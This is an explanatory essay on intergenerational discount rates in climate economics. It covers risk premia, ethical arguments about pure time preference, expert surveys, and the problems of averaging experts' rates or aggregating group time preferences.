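Whether a public project should carry a risk premium depends on how closely its benefits follow the rest of the economy, which economists measure with a number called β (beta). The discount rate should be above the safe rate if β is positive, because the benefits are largest when people are already doing well, and below it if β is negative, because the project then works like insurance. The next table uses American returns on bonds and shares, with the β of shares set at 1.

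| β of climate benefits | Discount rate | Present value of $1,000,000 of expected harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | $1,700 |
| 0.5 | 4.25% | $16,000 |
| 0 | 1.9% | $152,000 |
| −0.5 | −0.45% | $1,570,000 |

Barrage and Nordhaus chose a climate beta of 0.5 for DICE-2023, while Weitzman's view of climate policy as insurance implies a negative one. Giglio and colleagues modelled climate change as a rare disaster and found that the discount rate for preventing it should be below the safe rate at every horizon. The correct beta is in principle a factual question, but a century of share prices doesn't settle it, so economists have to make a judgement about it before they can use market data.

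The size of the premium is also hard to explain. In the standard model that Millner and Heal present, the premium is β × η × the variance of consumption growth. With η at 2 and annual fluctuations in consumption of about 3%, as in Gollier and Hammitt, a project with a β of 1 should earn a premium of only 0.18 points. To reach 4.7 points, η would have to be about 52. An economist who uses this model's premium will therefore get a discount rate close to the safe rate whatever β is. Using the stock market's premium instead means relying on a number that the model can't explain.

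The choice of return also affects Eden's example. Her 6% comes from estimates of the return on capital in general, but the people in her model save by buying bonds. With the American bond return of 1.9% and Stern's 1.4%, $100 for an 80-year-old is worth as much as $74 for a 20-year-old, rather than $7.40. The conflict remains, but many people could accept it.

### How far prices can take a planner

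Market data are most useful over short periods. Gollier and Hammitt think the interest rate is the right discount rate for a safe project if its benefits arrive within the lifetime of safe assets that people trade, which they put at 20 or 30 years. Beyond that, even bonds from the most reliable governments carry a risk of inflation or default.

Millner and Heal also find that in a perfect market, a small project whose benefits are worth more than its costs at market prices is worth doing, whatever the planner thinks about future generations. She can sell benefits whose timing she dislikes and buy others she prefers. But a project that fails this test may still be worth doing, because she may value its benefits enough to make up for their low market value.

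δ cannot be inferred from interest rates alone, because different combinations of the Ramsey rule's three inputs can give the same rate. Nordhaus's model runs fitted the same 5.5% return with a δ of 1.5% and with a δ of 0.1%. Safe returns are even harder to interpret. Gollier and Hammitt reject any pure time preference, and with η at 2 and growth at 2% they get a discount rate of 4%. This is about twice what American bonds paid, so by this standard people in the twentieth century invested too much for their richer descendants. Ordinary uncertainty about growth lowers the 4% only to 3.73%. Matching the bond return with the same η and growth rate would require a δ of about −2%. That would mean counting later welfare for more than present welfare, which neither Stern nor Nordhaus proposed.

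## Is it wrong to give welfare less weight because it comes later?

Market returns can't determine δ, so choosing a value for it requires an ethical argument. English economists of the early twentieth century scorned any value above zero. Arthur Pigou blamed pure time preference on a defective "telescopic faculty", Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible", and Roy Harrod thought it "a polite expression for rapacity". Arrow (1995) quotes all three in his lecture *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, but ends by disagreeing with them.

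Nordhaus blamed Stern's near-zero δ on the British utilitarian tradition. But Mogensen (2022), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, points out that the view that welfare shouldn't count for less because it comes later is widespread among moral philosophers, including opponents of utilitarianism such as John Rawls.

### The argument from impartiality

The case for a zero δ has three premises.

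1. An equal gain in welfare is equally valuable whoever gets it, unless the people differ in some way that matters morally.
2. The date at which a person lives does not matter morally in itself.
3. A government whose policies affect several generations should choose the policy with the most valuable results.

If all three are true, a government should not count anyone's welfare for less merely because it comes later.

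Arrow connects the premise about equal value with universalizability, the principle that a moral judgement can treat people differently because of their morally relevant features, but not simply because of who they are. Wealth may be such a feature, so the premise is compatible with the growth term of the Ramsey rule. The philosopher Simon Caney, whom Mogensen quotes, defends the premise about dates by saying that a person's place in time doesn't make her more or less deserving, or her needs more or less pressing. Most of the objections are to the step from what is most valuable to what a government should do, which has received less attention than the premises.

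Greaves reports two further arguments for a zero δ. One comes from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, that her life would go slightly better in the next, and that it makes no difference to anybody else. Living later is then better for her and worse for nobody, which should make it an improvement. With δ at 1%, a planner would call a hundred-year delay a change for the worse unless it made Sarah's life at least 2.7 times as good. (The example assumes that somebody born a century later, presumably to different parents, could still be Sarah.)

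The other argument, from the philosopher John Broome, is about how someone with a positive δ should value past welfare. If earlier welfare always counts for more, then at 1.5% a year a death five hundred years ago was about 1,700 times as bad as a similar death today, which is absurd. If δ applies only to the future, the planner's judgements change as time passes. Greaves's example is Ben, who discounts his future enjoyment by 60% a day but counts past and present enjoyment in full. On Monday he can choose one doughnut on Tuesday or two on Wednesday. He values the one at 0.4 and the two at 0.32, so he chooses the one. By Wednesday he thinks two would have been better, and he could have predicted this on Monday.

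Greaves doesn't treat this as decisive. Ben regrets his choice, but he never wants to reverse it while he still can. That is arguably less bad than making a plan one expects to abandon.

### How a small rate grows

The table gives the number of future lives that count for as much as one life today if a government discounts lives at a constant rate δ.

| δ | Lives in 100 years | 300 years | 500 years |
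|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 20 | 145 |
| 1.5% | 4.4 | 87 | 1,710 |
| 5% | 132 | 2.3 million | 39 billion |

If a government discounts welfare at 5% a year, it should save one person now rather than everyone alive in five hundred years, unless there are more than 39 billion people then. Cowen and Parfit made a similar comparison, saying that at 5% a death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in four hundred years. With annual compounding the figure is about 285 million, and it takes some 425 years to pass a billion, but this correction does little to help defend the rate.

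They also asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra had wanted a second helping of dessert. Greene (2024) repeats the example in *Social bias, not time bias*. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one unit of welfare in Cleopatra's time outweighs more than 700 million units today.

These examples are hard to accept, but they are this extreme because they apply the same rate for centuries. Someone who discounted the next two or three generations a little and then stopped would get none of these numbers.

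### Extinction risk without impatience

Stern's δ of 0.1% represents the chance that nobody will be there to benefit. If we knew for certain that humanity would survive another thousand years, a planner who discounts only for extinction would give welfare in the year 3000 its full weight, whereas an impatient planner would still discount it.

The idea of discounting future wellbeing by the probability that it will never arrive dates from the start of the theory. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, Keynes suggested it to Ramsey. Ramsey neither accepted the suggestion nor argued against it, and assumed that no disaster would occur.

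An extinction risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity about a 61% chance of lasting 500 years and a 37% chance of lasting 1,000. Beard and Kaczmarek note that if this were the true figure today, people would be more likely to die in a human extinction than in a car crash. The risk could also change over time. If it were 0.1% a year for the next century and 0.01% afterwards, the chance of lasting 500 years would be 87%, and the extinction part of the discount rate would have to fall along with the risk.

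The distinction between impatience and extinction risk matters most for policies that make extinction less likely. Suppose a policy permanently halves the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, and each year of human life contains the same amount of welfare. The expected future doubles from 1,000 years to 2,000, so a planner with no impatience sees a gain of 100%. If she also discounts welfare by 1.5% a year out of impatience, the future is worth about 62.5 years of present welfare before the policy and 64.5 after it, a gain of only 3%. If she keeps the extinction rate fixed despite the policy, she sees no gain, so she has to count the change in risk separately.

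### Does a zero δ demand too much saving?

Economists' best-known objection to giving all generations equal weight is that it would impoverish the present one. They usually argue this with a simple model in which each unit of capital produces r units of output a year and there is no other source of growth. The Ramsey rule then gives the optimal share of output to save.

1. The planner keeps saving until the return on capital equals δ + ηg. Consumption should therefore grow at the rate g = (r − δ) / η.
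2. For consumption to keep growing at that rate, the stock of capital, K, has to grow at the same rate. This takes saving of g × K a year.
3. Output is r × K. The share saved is therefore g / r, or (r − δ) / (ηr).

With a return on capital of 4%, the formula gives these shares.

| δ | η | Share of output saved | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% | Stern's values |
| 0.1% | 2 | 49% | Stern's δ, with η doubled |
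| 0 | 1.5 | 67% | the case Arrow objects to |
| 1% | 1.5 | 50% | the δ Arrow recommends |
| 1.5% | 2 | 31% | Nordhaus's values |

If two societies started with the same capital and one saved 97.5% of its output while the other saved 25%, the first would initially consume one thirtieth as much as the second. Its consumption would grow by 3.9% a year instead of 1%, but it would take about 117 years to catch up. Several generations would spend their lives poor so that later ones could be very rich.

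In *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, Smith distinguishes two complaints about the high saving rates that a near-zero δ implies. Dasgupta objected that people should not save so much, and Weitzman that they don't in practice. Only Dasgupta's complaint bears on whether δ ought to be zero.

Arrow also objected on moral grounds that a δ of zero would require the present generation to save too much. When δ is zero, the formula for the optimal saving rate reduces to 1/η, regardless of the return on capital, as Ramsey had shown in 1928. Arrow thought that η was 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two thirds of output. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation", and noted that even Ramsey had found the saving required by his rule far greater than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow concluded that δ has to be positive and proposed, "very tentatively",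 about 1%.

However, Arrow's δ of 1% doesn't solve his problem. With his η and a 4% return on capital, it lowers the saving share only from 67% to 50%. Lowering it to 25% would take a δ of 2.5%, at which welfare a century away keeps about 8% of its weight.

According to Greaves, Dasgupta is among those who would instead keep δ at zero and use a higher η. With δ at 0.1%, an η of 3.9 gives a saving share of 25%. The planner saves less because the people she is saving for will be richer, and she doesn't have to care less about them. This answers the objection better, since a saving share of 97.5% seems wrong precisely because poor people are making sacrifices for rich ones. But a high η has the drawbacks already seen in Nordhaus's model runs. It requires massive redistribution today and weakens the case for deep cuts in emissions.

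Other economists blamed the model. Dietz and colleagues, who worked with Stern, pointed out that assuming more technical progress lowers the optimal saving share, because people in the future will be better off even without our help. In a post excerpted by Econlib, the economist Brad DeLong thought that Dasgupta had overlooked how much output in his model differs from reported GDP. DeLong put consumption at 77.5% of output and called this "far from absurd". But he agreed with Dasgupta that η was the parameter that mattered, and thought Stern should have tried values from 1 to 5. Raising η from 1 to 5 in the simple model lowers the saving share from 97.5% to 19.5%.

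Cowen, Parfit and Caney give a more general reply, that future welfare can be just as valuable as present welfare without anybody having a duty to produce as much of it as possible. Most people think this way about charity. They accept that a stranger's life matters as much as their own, but also think they may keep most of their income. If there is a limit on how much one generation has to give up for others, it can rule out the 97.5% requirement while leaving δ at zero. Greaves adds that the case for such a limit is stronger between generations than within one. Critics of utilitarianism already object that it makes rich people give nearly everything to the poor, and here the people who give are poorer than the people who receive.

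Arrow holds a similar position. In the model he favours, each generation knows that it ought to treat all generations equally, but doesn't feel bound to sacrifice itself completely to that duty. The generations then save as if they were discounting the whole future at a constant rate, even though each would like all later generations to be treated alike. Discounting in this model reflects how much the living are prepared to give up, and gives no reason to think that a later person's welfare is worth less.

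### Favouring the generations closest to us

Parents care more about their own children than about other people's, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong. Perhaps it is also acceptable for a generation to favour its children and grandchildren over remote descendants. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticized Stern for leaving out this argument. They trace the idea to David Hume, think it is probably close to what people around the world believe, and conclude that it implies a positive δ. Stern later called this the only ethical argument for a positive δ with "some traction".

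Mogensen took his title from that remark and worked the argument out in detail. He starts with a gap in Caney's reasoning. A man who cares more about his wife than about strangers doesn't think that strangers have a lower moral status, and he doesn't expect everyone else to put her first. His reason is *agent-relative*, which means it depends on his own relationship to her. Similarly, someone can care less about distant generations without thinking that they matter less in themselves.

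One of Parfit's two objections to what Mogensen calls *discounting for kinship* was that special relationships make no difference when it comes to inflicting grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and you can divert it onto a track with one person on it, you have a much stronger reason not to divert it when that person is your child.

Parfit's other objection, that we owe some concern even to complete strangers, is harder to answer. We surely shouldn't care less about our own descendants than about strangers alive today, so family ties add to a basic level of concern, and only the added part can fade with time. But a constant δ eventually pushes the weight of our descendants' welfare below any such minimum. At 1.5% a year, the welfare of people five hundred years from now would get a weight of 1/1,710, which is acceptable only if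 we would also put one of ourselves ahead of 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this would take excessive clan loyalty, and finds it plausible that the weight should never fall below 1/500. A δ of 1.5% reaches that minimum after about 417 years, and δ would have to be zero from then on.

Mogensen accepts that δ must decline. But a declining δ makes a society *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it will later reverse its own plans without having learned anything new. Suppose strangers get a weight of 0.1, and kinship adds 0.9 for the present generation, an amount that halves with each later generation. Great-grandchildren then have a weight of about 0.21 and their children about 0.16. People today would therefore choose 15 units of welfare for the great-grandchildren's children over 10 for the great-grandchildren. When the great-grandchildren are in charge, they will give themselves a weight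 of 1 and their children 0.55, so they will take the 10.

Broome regards this kind of inconsistency as irrational. Mogensen replies that rationality demands consistency only within a single mind. The people who make the plan and the people who overturn it are different people with different families, so they can disagree without being irrational. This seems right as a defence of each generation, but it is less help to a government that is planning an eighty-year project and needs to know whether its successors will finish it.

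Someone in Norway is usually no more closely related to poor people in Bangladesh today than to the Bangladeshis of 2150, so kinship gives her no reason to favour the living when choosing between development aid and cutting emissions. Mogensen responds to this problem by asking what humanity as a whole should do. In his example, Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a third person are drowning, and the two mothers can save two of them if they work together. Neither mother has a reason of her own to put the other's child before the third person, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, the next generation consists entirely of the children of people alive today, so humanity as a whole may have reason to favour it over later ones.

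Mogensen leaves open who belongs to this "world community" and how a group can have reasons that its members lack. The argument also applies only to decisions that the world makes together. National treasuries set most of the discount rates that governments use, and their decisions still affect unrelated strangers.

Even if the argument succeeds, it permits far more partiality than it requires. A parent may buy her child an expensive present instead of giving the money to children in extreme poverty, but she may also give the money away. Similarly, a government that chose a δ of zero might be doing more than it had to, but it would be odd to call that an ethical mistake. Kinship also doesn't resolve the worry about sacrifice. With a floor of 1/500, a benefit to ten billion people in the far future counts as much as the same benefit to twenty million people now, and there may be many such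 generations.

Beard and Kaczmarek defend a positive δ partly by appealing to fairness. They expect later generations to be better off, and think it unfair to burden people today for their sake. Parfit had objected that some future people will be badly off, and that it is wrong to discount their welfare because they happen to have rich contemporaries. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that those contemporaries are the ones who should help. Jeff Bezos can do far more for today's poor than a prosperous Victorian could have, and with less sacrifice. But this argument supports discounting only while growth continues, and only if the future rich do help. It depends on a forecast about wealth and generosity, whereas pure time preference was supposed to depend only on the date.

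### If the future never ends

A planner who gives every generation equal weight adds up welfare over all future time. If humanity lasts forever, the total may be infinite, and the planner can't use infinite totals to rank futures. For example, the total is infinite in an endless future where everyone has a good life, and it is also infinite in one where everyone has a slightly better life.

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans asked whether a different way of ranking endless futures could avoid the problem. As Arrow summarizes the result, Koopmans imposed two conditions. A future that is never worse than another and is better at some date must rank higher, and the ranking must be continuous, meaning that very small changes in what people get don't produce sudden jumps. He proved that any ranking that meets both conditions must be impatient. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved a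 closely related result about treating generations equally, which means that swapping the welfare of two generations never makes a future better or worse. No complete ranking can treat generations equally, always prefer a future that is better for someone and worse for nobody, and also be continuous.

Arrow gives an example of how equal treatment goes wrong. Only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up yields a small benefit every year forever. Its loss is finite, but infinitely many generations gain, so however much it gives up, it should give up more, until it has given up its entire income. Arrow concedes that the set-up is very artificial, but thinks a sound ranking should cope with any physically possible set of options, not just realistic ones. If every generation can invest, the result is absurd in a different way, because reinvesting the money would always do more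 good than spending it, so nobody ever gets to spend it. Rendall, in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, recalls that Koopmans called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The saving formula has the same problem when η is 1 and δ is zero, since the prescribed saving rate is then 100% for every generation.

The obvious reply is that humanity won't last forever, so a government doesn't need to rank endless futures. Stern's 0.1% annual allowance for the risk of extinction makes expected total welfare finite, at about a thousand years' worth if every year is equally good.

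Greaves reports other responses to the theorems. The economist Christian Gollier doubts that a planner needs to find the best possible future, because she can often tell that a project improves on the status quo without knowing what would be best. Greaves points out that this doesn't help if the totals being compared are undefined. Lars-Gunnar Svensson questioned the need for the kind of continuity that Koopmans and Diamond assume, and showed that without it a complete ranking can treat generations equally and meet their other conditions. Dasgupta's reply is the most useful in practice. Even if the theorems require a positive δ, any positive number satisfies them, so they give no reason to prefer 1% to a billionth of 1%.

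Koopmans himself never took his theorem as a moral case for impatience. Arrow quotes him as having "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations.

### Distance in time or distance between people?

Greene thinks both sides have been arguing about the wrong thing. People are impatient about their own pleasures, but in the experiments he cites, this impatience shrinks or disappears when they decide about the timing of someone else's. It also weakens for events that are not experiences, such as a friend talking about them behind their back. Benefits to future generations are never the chooser's own experiences, so there is little reason to expect ordinary impatience to apply to them.

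Impatience also seems to depend on having to wait, and people don't wait for things that happen after they die. Greene imagines choosing between one cookie now and two cookies in ten hours, if you will spend those ten hours unconscious in a stasis chamber. The wait would feel like a few seconds, and most of the temptation to take the single cookie would go away.

Greene attributes people's weaker concern for remote generations to *social bias*, the tendency to care less about people who seem less close to us. Psychologists measure something similar by asking people to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them. A participant might choose between $25 for herself and $100 for the person at a certain place on the list, and the experimenter varies the amounts until she has no preference. On Greene's view, Cleopatra might have put her dessert ahead of a stranger's life, but she would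 have cared equally about a stranger living in 1522 and one living in 2022.

Greene says a planner like Stern's can keep the same policies, but should defend her δ of zero as a refusal to favour people who are socially close. Greene suggests that economists who want to follow people's actual preferences relabel δ as an estimate of social preference and, as the research improves, measure social distance directly. Social distance might explain why people in surveys discount lives saved in the near future more steeply than lives saved in the distant future. A stranger in two hundred years may seem much more remote than a grandchild, but a stranger in four hundred years may seem hardly more remote than one in two hundred.

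Greene's account of impatience is persuasive, but the evidence for the alternative he proposes is thin. A list of the hundred people closest to someone includes nobody who will be born in 2200, and he admits that the research is in its infancy. Social bias would also be an awkward guide for a government. Greene suggests that Cleopatra might have given up her dessert for a future queen but not for a future commoner. A treasury that copied the public's sense of closeness could discount foreigners and minorities along with the unborn, and it would need a moral argument to decide which of these biases to respect.

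### The premises still in dispute

Few of these writers claim that a date has moral importance in itself. Even Beard and Kaczmarek, who defend a positive δ, call it absurd to think that present wellbeing is simply better than future wellbeing. Saad (2023) is an exception. In *The Sooner the Better*, he argues that good events are better when they happen earlier. His argument relies on giving at least a little credence to the growing block theory of time, according to which the past and present exist but the future does not yet.

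The premise about equal value is also widely accepted, although Koopmans and Diamond showed that it can't always be used to rank endless futures. The serious disagreement is over whether a government must choose whatever is most valuable from an impartial point of view, or may represent people alive today and favour those closest to them. Neither logic nor data on saving or kinship settles this disagreement.

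The choice matters less for the very distant future than for the next few centuries. Mogensen's kind of partiality is incompatible with a constant 1.5% rate in the long run, and the theorems about endless futures don't support any particular rate. A planner who wants to keep discounting welfare at 1% or more for many centuries, after allowing for extinction, has to rely mainly on the argument about excessive saving. She then has to explain why she prefers giving later people less weight to raising η or limiting what the present generation owes them.

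## How far do experts disagree, and can their rates be averaged?

Most specialists may hold views somewhere between Stern's and Nordhaus's. A government that cannot settle the discount rate by argument could survey them and use a typical answer.

Weitzman published a survey of this kind in 2001. He asked more than 2,000 economists which real interest rate to use for climate projects, and their answers ran from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4%. He didn't ask for reasons. Someone who answered 6% might have been impatient, expected rapid growth, or been thinking of stock market returns.

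### What economists recommend

In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked experts for the parts of the rate as well as the total. They found 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. In 2014, 197 of them responded, and 185 of those gave numbers.

Each economist was asked to imagine advising an international organization on public projects whose effects last more than a hundred years. The economists recommended values for δ and η and forecast growth and the safe interest rate. They also divided 100% of the weight between justice towards future generations and expected market returns as grounds for choosing a discount rate. Finally, they recommended a discount rate and gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable with. These rates were for benefits already adjusted for risk, so they should not include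 a risk premium.

The recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of 2.27%. The most common δ was zero, and 38% of the economists gave 0.1% or less, roughly Stern's position. But the median δ was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and one economist gave a δ as high as 8%. The IPCC reported in 2014 that experts broadly agreed on a δ at or near zero, but Drupp and colleagues could not confirm this.

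The economists agreed more about which rates they could accept. A majority of 77% were comfortable with a rate of 2%, more than with any other rate. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58%, and 31% accepted 4.5%, which the survey team took as Nordhaus's long-term rate. Nearly all the economists (92%) were comfortable with at least one rate between 1% and 3%.

The interval from 1% to 3% is wide when the benefits are distant, even though that last figure sounds like near-consensus. The present value of preventing a million dollars of harm a century from now is $370,000 at 1% and $52,000 at 3%. The economists' own ranges were wider still, averaging 1.1% to 4.1%, and the present value at the bottom of that range is about nineteen times the value at the top.

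The sample has some weaknesses. Anyone who had co-authored one relevant article counted as an expert, and fewer than a third of the 627 gave numbers. Europeans were more likely to respond, and they recommended lower rates (1.9% on average, compared with 2.6% for everyone else). However, a few economists who ignored the survey but answered a later follow-up gave much the same rates as the original respondents.

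The economists' views about method strongly affected the rates they recommended. The team's statistical estimate was that someone who relied entirely on market returns would recommend a rate two percentage points higher than someone who relied entirely on moral grounds. About 80% thought both mattered, and on average they gave moral grounds 61.5% of the weight.

Most of them also departed from the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each economist's own δ, η and growth forecast into the rule, the average result was 3.48%, more than a percentage point above the average recommendation. Only 36 people recommended the rate that the rule gave for their own inputs. Some economists said they had lowered the rate because growth is uncertain, but to explain the gaps, consumption growth would typically have to fluctuate by 10 or 11% a year, about three times the usual estimate. Others mentioned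 the rising relative value of environmental goods, which Sterner and Persson had modelled.

### Asking philosophers

Economists have no special training in ethics, so a survey of economists is an odd way to choose δ. In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting. They found 46, and 29 replied. Only 15 of these gave any numbers, and some questions got as few as ten answers.

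| | Economists, median | Economists, mean | Philosophers, median | Philosophers, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social discount rate | 2.0% | 2.27% | 2.4% | 2.27% |
| δ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| η | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Weight on moral grounds | 70% | 61.5% | 80% | 78.5% |

The philosophers chose a lower δ, with 64% setting it at zero, compared with 25% of the economists. Yet the two groups' mean discount rates were the same to two decimal places, and all but one of the philosophers who gave a range accepted 2%. The exact match is partly luck, because there were so few answers. If one philosopher had answered 5% instead of 2%, the philosophers' mean would have risen by at least 0.2 percentage points.

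Many of the philosophers didn't think a single rate could express their view, which may be why nearly half gave no numbers. One wanted an η of zero for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. Another refused to divide 100% between moral and factual grounds, arguing that one has to know the facts before asking what justice requires. The averages leave out the people who objected most to the question, so the written comments are better evidence of what philosophers think.

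Nesje and colleagues also ran a recent climate-economy model with the median views of economists and of philosophers. Both sets of views led to policies that keep warming to 1.5°C in 2100, with a social cost of carbon slightly above $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. An economist and a philosopher with views typical of their professions could therefore support the same climate policy.

### The British survey of 2026

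For their review of the Treasury's discount rate, Freeman and Groom ran a new survey in early 2026. They advertised it on social media, through professional societies and in university departments, and anyone could answer. Among other things, they asked whether the government should keep basing its rate on society's time preference, as in the Ramsey rule, or switch to basing it on returns to capital.

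Of the 109 people who answered, 68% preferred the time-preference approach, 10% preferred market returns and 22% were unsure. Among the 14 academic specialists the reviewers had contacted personally, 43% chose time preference and 43% were unsure. The respondents were self-selected, and the question presented one option as the status quo, so the 68% is weak evidence of what economists believe. The answers do suggest that the dispute between Stern's method and Nordhaus's is still open, even among people who know the subject well.

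### Many routes to 2%

People may agree on a discount rate for quite different reasons. Here are four imaginary advisers who would all recommend 2% today.

| Adviser | Reasoning | Rate today | Rate if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | δ = 0, η = 1, growth 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Ben | δ = 1%, η = 1, growth 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Carla | δ = 0, η = 2, growth 1.5%, minus 1 point because growth is uncertain | 2% | −1% |
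| David | Safe bonds are expected to return 2% | 2% | 2%, unless bond returns change |

Anna and Ben disagree about both ethics and growth, but these disagreements happen to cancel out in their discount rates. Carla cares as much about future people as Anna does and is more averse to inequality, but she worries more about a bad future. David doesn't need a view about δ and may not have one.

If growth stopped, Ben would put the present value of a million dollars of harm a century away at $370,000, Anna at $1 million and Carla at about $2.7 million. David's figure would stay at $138,000 until bond returns changed. The advisers would also disagree about health benefits, to which the growth term does not apply. Anna would not discount them at all, while Ben would discount them by 1% a year.

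The surveys support using 2% for now, but an official who knows only that figure can't tell how to revise it when the forecasts change. She also needs the advisers' reasons for it, including their choice of δ, on which the surveys found the least agreement.

### Averaging discount factors

Suppose the government consults two experts, one who favours 1% and another who favours 7%. The obvious compromise is 4%. Weitzman instead averaged the experts' *discount factors*, the numbers by which each would multiply a future benefit to get its present value. With continuous compounding, the factor for a benefit t years away is e^(−rt). If the two experts get equal weight, the combined factor is

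½ e^(−0.01t) + ½ e^(−0.07t)

The single rate that would give the same result is the negative natural logarithm of the combined factor, divided by t.

| Years away | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.030 | 0.318 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
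| 200 | 0.135 | 0.000001 | 0.068 | 1.3% |

The equivalent rate falls over time although neither expert's rate does. At 7%, a million dollars in a century is worth only about $900 today, so the impatient expert's estimate adds almost nothing to the average value, and raising his rate to 10% would barely change it. The average is about $184,000, roughly half the patient expert's estimate at 1%. Averaging the rates instead and discounting at 4% would give about $18,000, a tenth as much.

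Weitzman gave each of his 2,000 economists equal weight, which produced a discount rate that declined with the length of the delay. Drupp and colleagues note that equal weighting proved controversial. They don't endorse any formula for combining their own respondents' views and instead use the rate acceptable to the most respondents.

### Are the experts disagreeing about facts or values?

Freeman and Groom (2015), cited by Drupp and colleagues, showed that the right way to combine the answers depends on why the experts differ. They may be making different forecasts of the same quantity, such as growth over the next century, or they may hold different values.

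When experts independently estimate the same number, their errors partly cancel. The 181 discount rates in the 2014 survey have a mean of 2.27% and a standard deviation of 1.62 percentage points. If they were independent estimates of one true rate, the standard error of their mean would be only about 0.12 points. A planner who read the survey this way would be confident that the true rate was close to 2.27% and would discount harm a century away at almost exactly that rate, valuing a million dollars of it at about $104,000 today.

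Differences in values do not cancel in this way, because they are not errors. If one person thinks δ should be zero and another thinks it should be higher, asking another thousand people would not make their disagreement smaller. If the planner gives each view equal weight, she has to average all the discount factors. Assuming that the survey's rates roughly follow a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values, the equivalent rate for a century is about 1.5%. The million dollars is then worth about $221,000, more than twice as much as before.

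Both calculations are too simple. The experts read the same articles and use the same growth statistics, so their forecasting errors are not independent. Their recommendations also mix facts with values. It would be better to combine the growth forecasts as forecasts and treat δ separately, but this requires asking experts for each component, as Drupp's team did.

Freeman and Groom ran into a related problem in 2026, when they wanted to combine the Ramsey rule with market evidence. They treated both as imperfect estimates of one true social rate. Under their formula, if the errors are independent, an estimate with a typical error of 1 point gets four times the weight of one with a typical error of 2 points. If the first estimate is 3% and the second 2%, the combined rate is 2.8%. (The formula first removes any known bias from the market estimate.)

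Weather forecasters can work out such weights from their past errors, but economists can't, because nobody ever observes the true social discount rate. Freeman and Groom conclude that there is no objective way to choose the weights and that they depend on professional judgement. Their formula still shows that market evidence is useful unless the Ramsey estimate is perfect or market returns carry no information.

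### The averaged planner changes her mind

A planner who averages the discount factors of the 1% and 7% experts has to choose between a public project that pays 100 in year 50 and one that pays 130 in year 60.

1. Today, the first project is worth 100 × 0.318 = 31.8 to her, and the second 130 × 0.282 = 36.6. She plans to wait for the 130.
2. In year 50 she asks the same two experts and averages their factors again. The 100 is available at once. The 130 is ten years away and is worth 130 × 0.701 = 91.1. She takes the 100.

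The planner learns nothing new before year 50, and neither expert changes his mind. The patient expert always prefers to wait, since at 1% the 130 is worth about 118 in year 50, and the impatient expert always prefers the 100. But the impatient expert's opinion counts for much more in year 50, when both projects are close, than it does today. Waiting from year 50 to year 60 returns about 2.6% a year. Today the planner requires only 1.2% a year, so she plans to wait, but in year 50 she requires 3.6%, so she takes the 100.

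This can cost her money. Suppose she starts with the right to receive 100 in year 50. Today she would pay up to 4.8 to exchange it for 130 in year 60, so she pays 4. In year 50 the claim to the 130 is worth only 91.1 to her, and she sells it for 92. She approved of each trade when she made it, but she ends up with 92 instead of 100 in year 50 and has also lost the 4 she paid today.

A new plan could make sense after fifty years if the experts had disagreed about facts, because the evidence gathered by then might have shown which of them was right, but no such evidence will settle a disagreement about values.

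### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that this trouble isn't peculiar to Weitzman's average. The theorem in Jackson and Yariv (2011), *Collective Dynamic Choice*, concerns a group that must choose one stream of consumption for all its members, as when a country decides how much to protect a shared climate. It makes these assumptions:

- Each member discounts the future at a constant rate, and the members' rates are not all the same.
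- If everyone prefers one stream to another, the group prefers it too.
- The group is time-consistent.

The only procedure that satisfies all of these conditions is to let one member decide everything. Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Time Preferences*, add that this holds even when the members get the same satisfaction from consumption at any given moment and differ only in patience.

The next table shows what goes wrong if the group agrees on a constant rate in the middle. Two people must choose among three plans for shared benefits, measured in units of welfare. For every ten years of delay, the impatient person multiplies a benefit by 0.2 and the patient one by 0.9. A planner proposes 0.5 as a compromise.

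| Factor per decade | Plan A: 10 in ten years | Plan B: 8 in ten years, 3 in twenty | Plan C: 2 now, 9 in twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (impatient) | 2.00 | 1.72 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 (compromise) | 5.00 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| 0.9 (patient) | 9.00 | 9.63 | 9.29 |

Both people prefer plan C to plan A, the impatient one because of the 2 units now and the patient one because of the 9 units later. The planner with the compromise rate is consistent, but she chooses A over C and so overrules a preference that both people share.

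Voting doesn't help either. The published version of the article, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), also shows that voting produces *intransitive* choices, meaning that a group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This happens in the table if the planner is counted as a third voter. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the outcome depends on which pair is voted on first.

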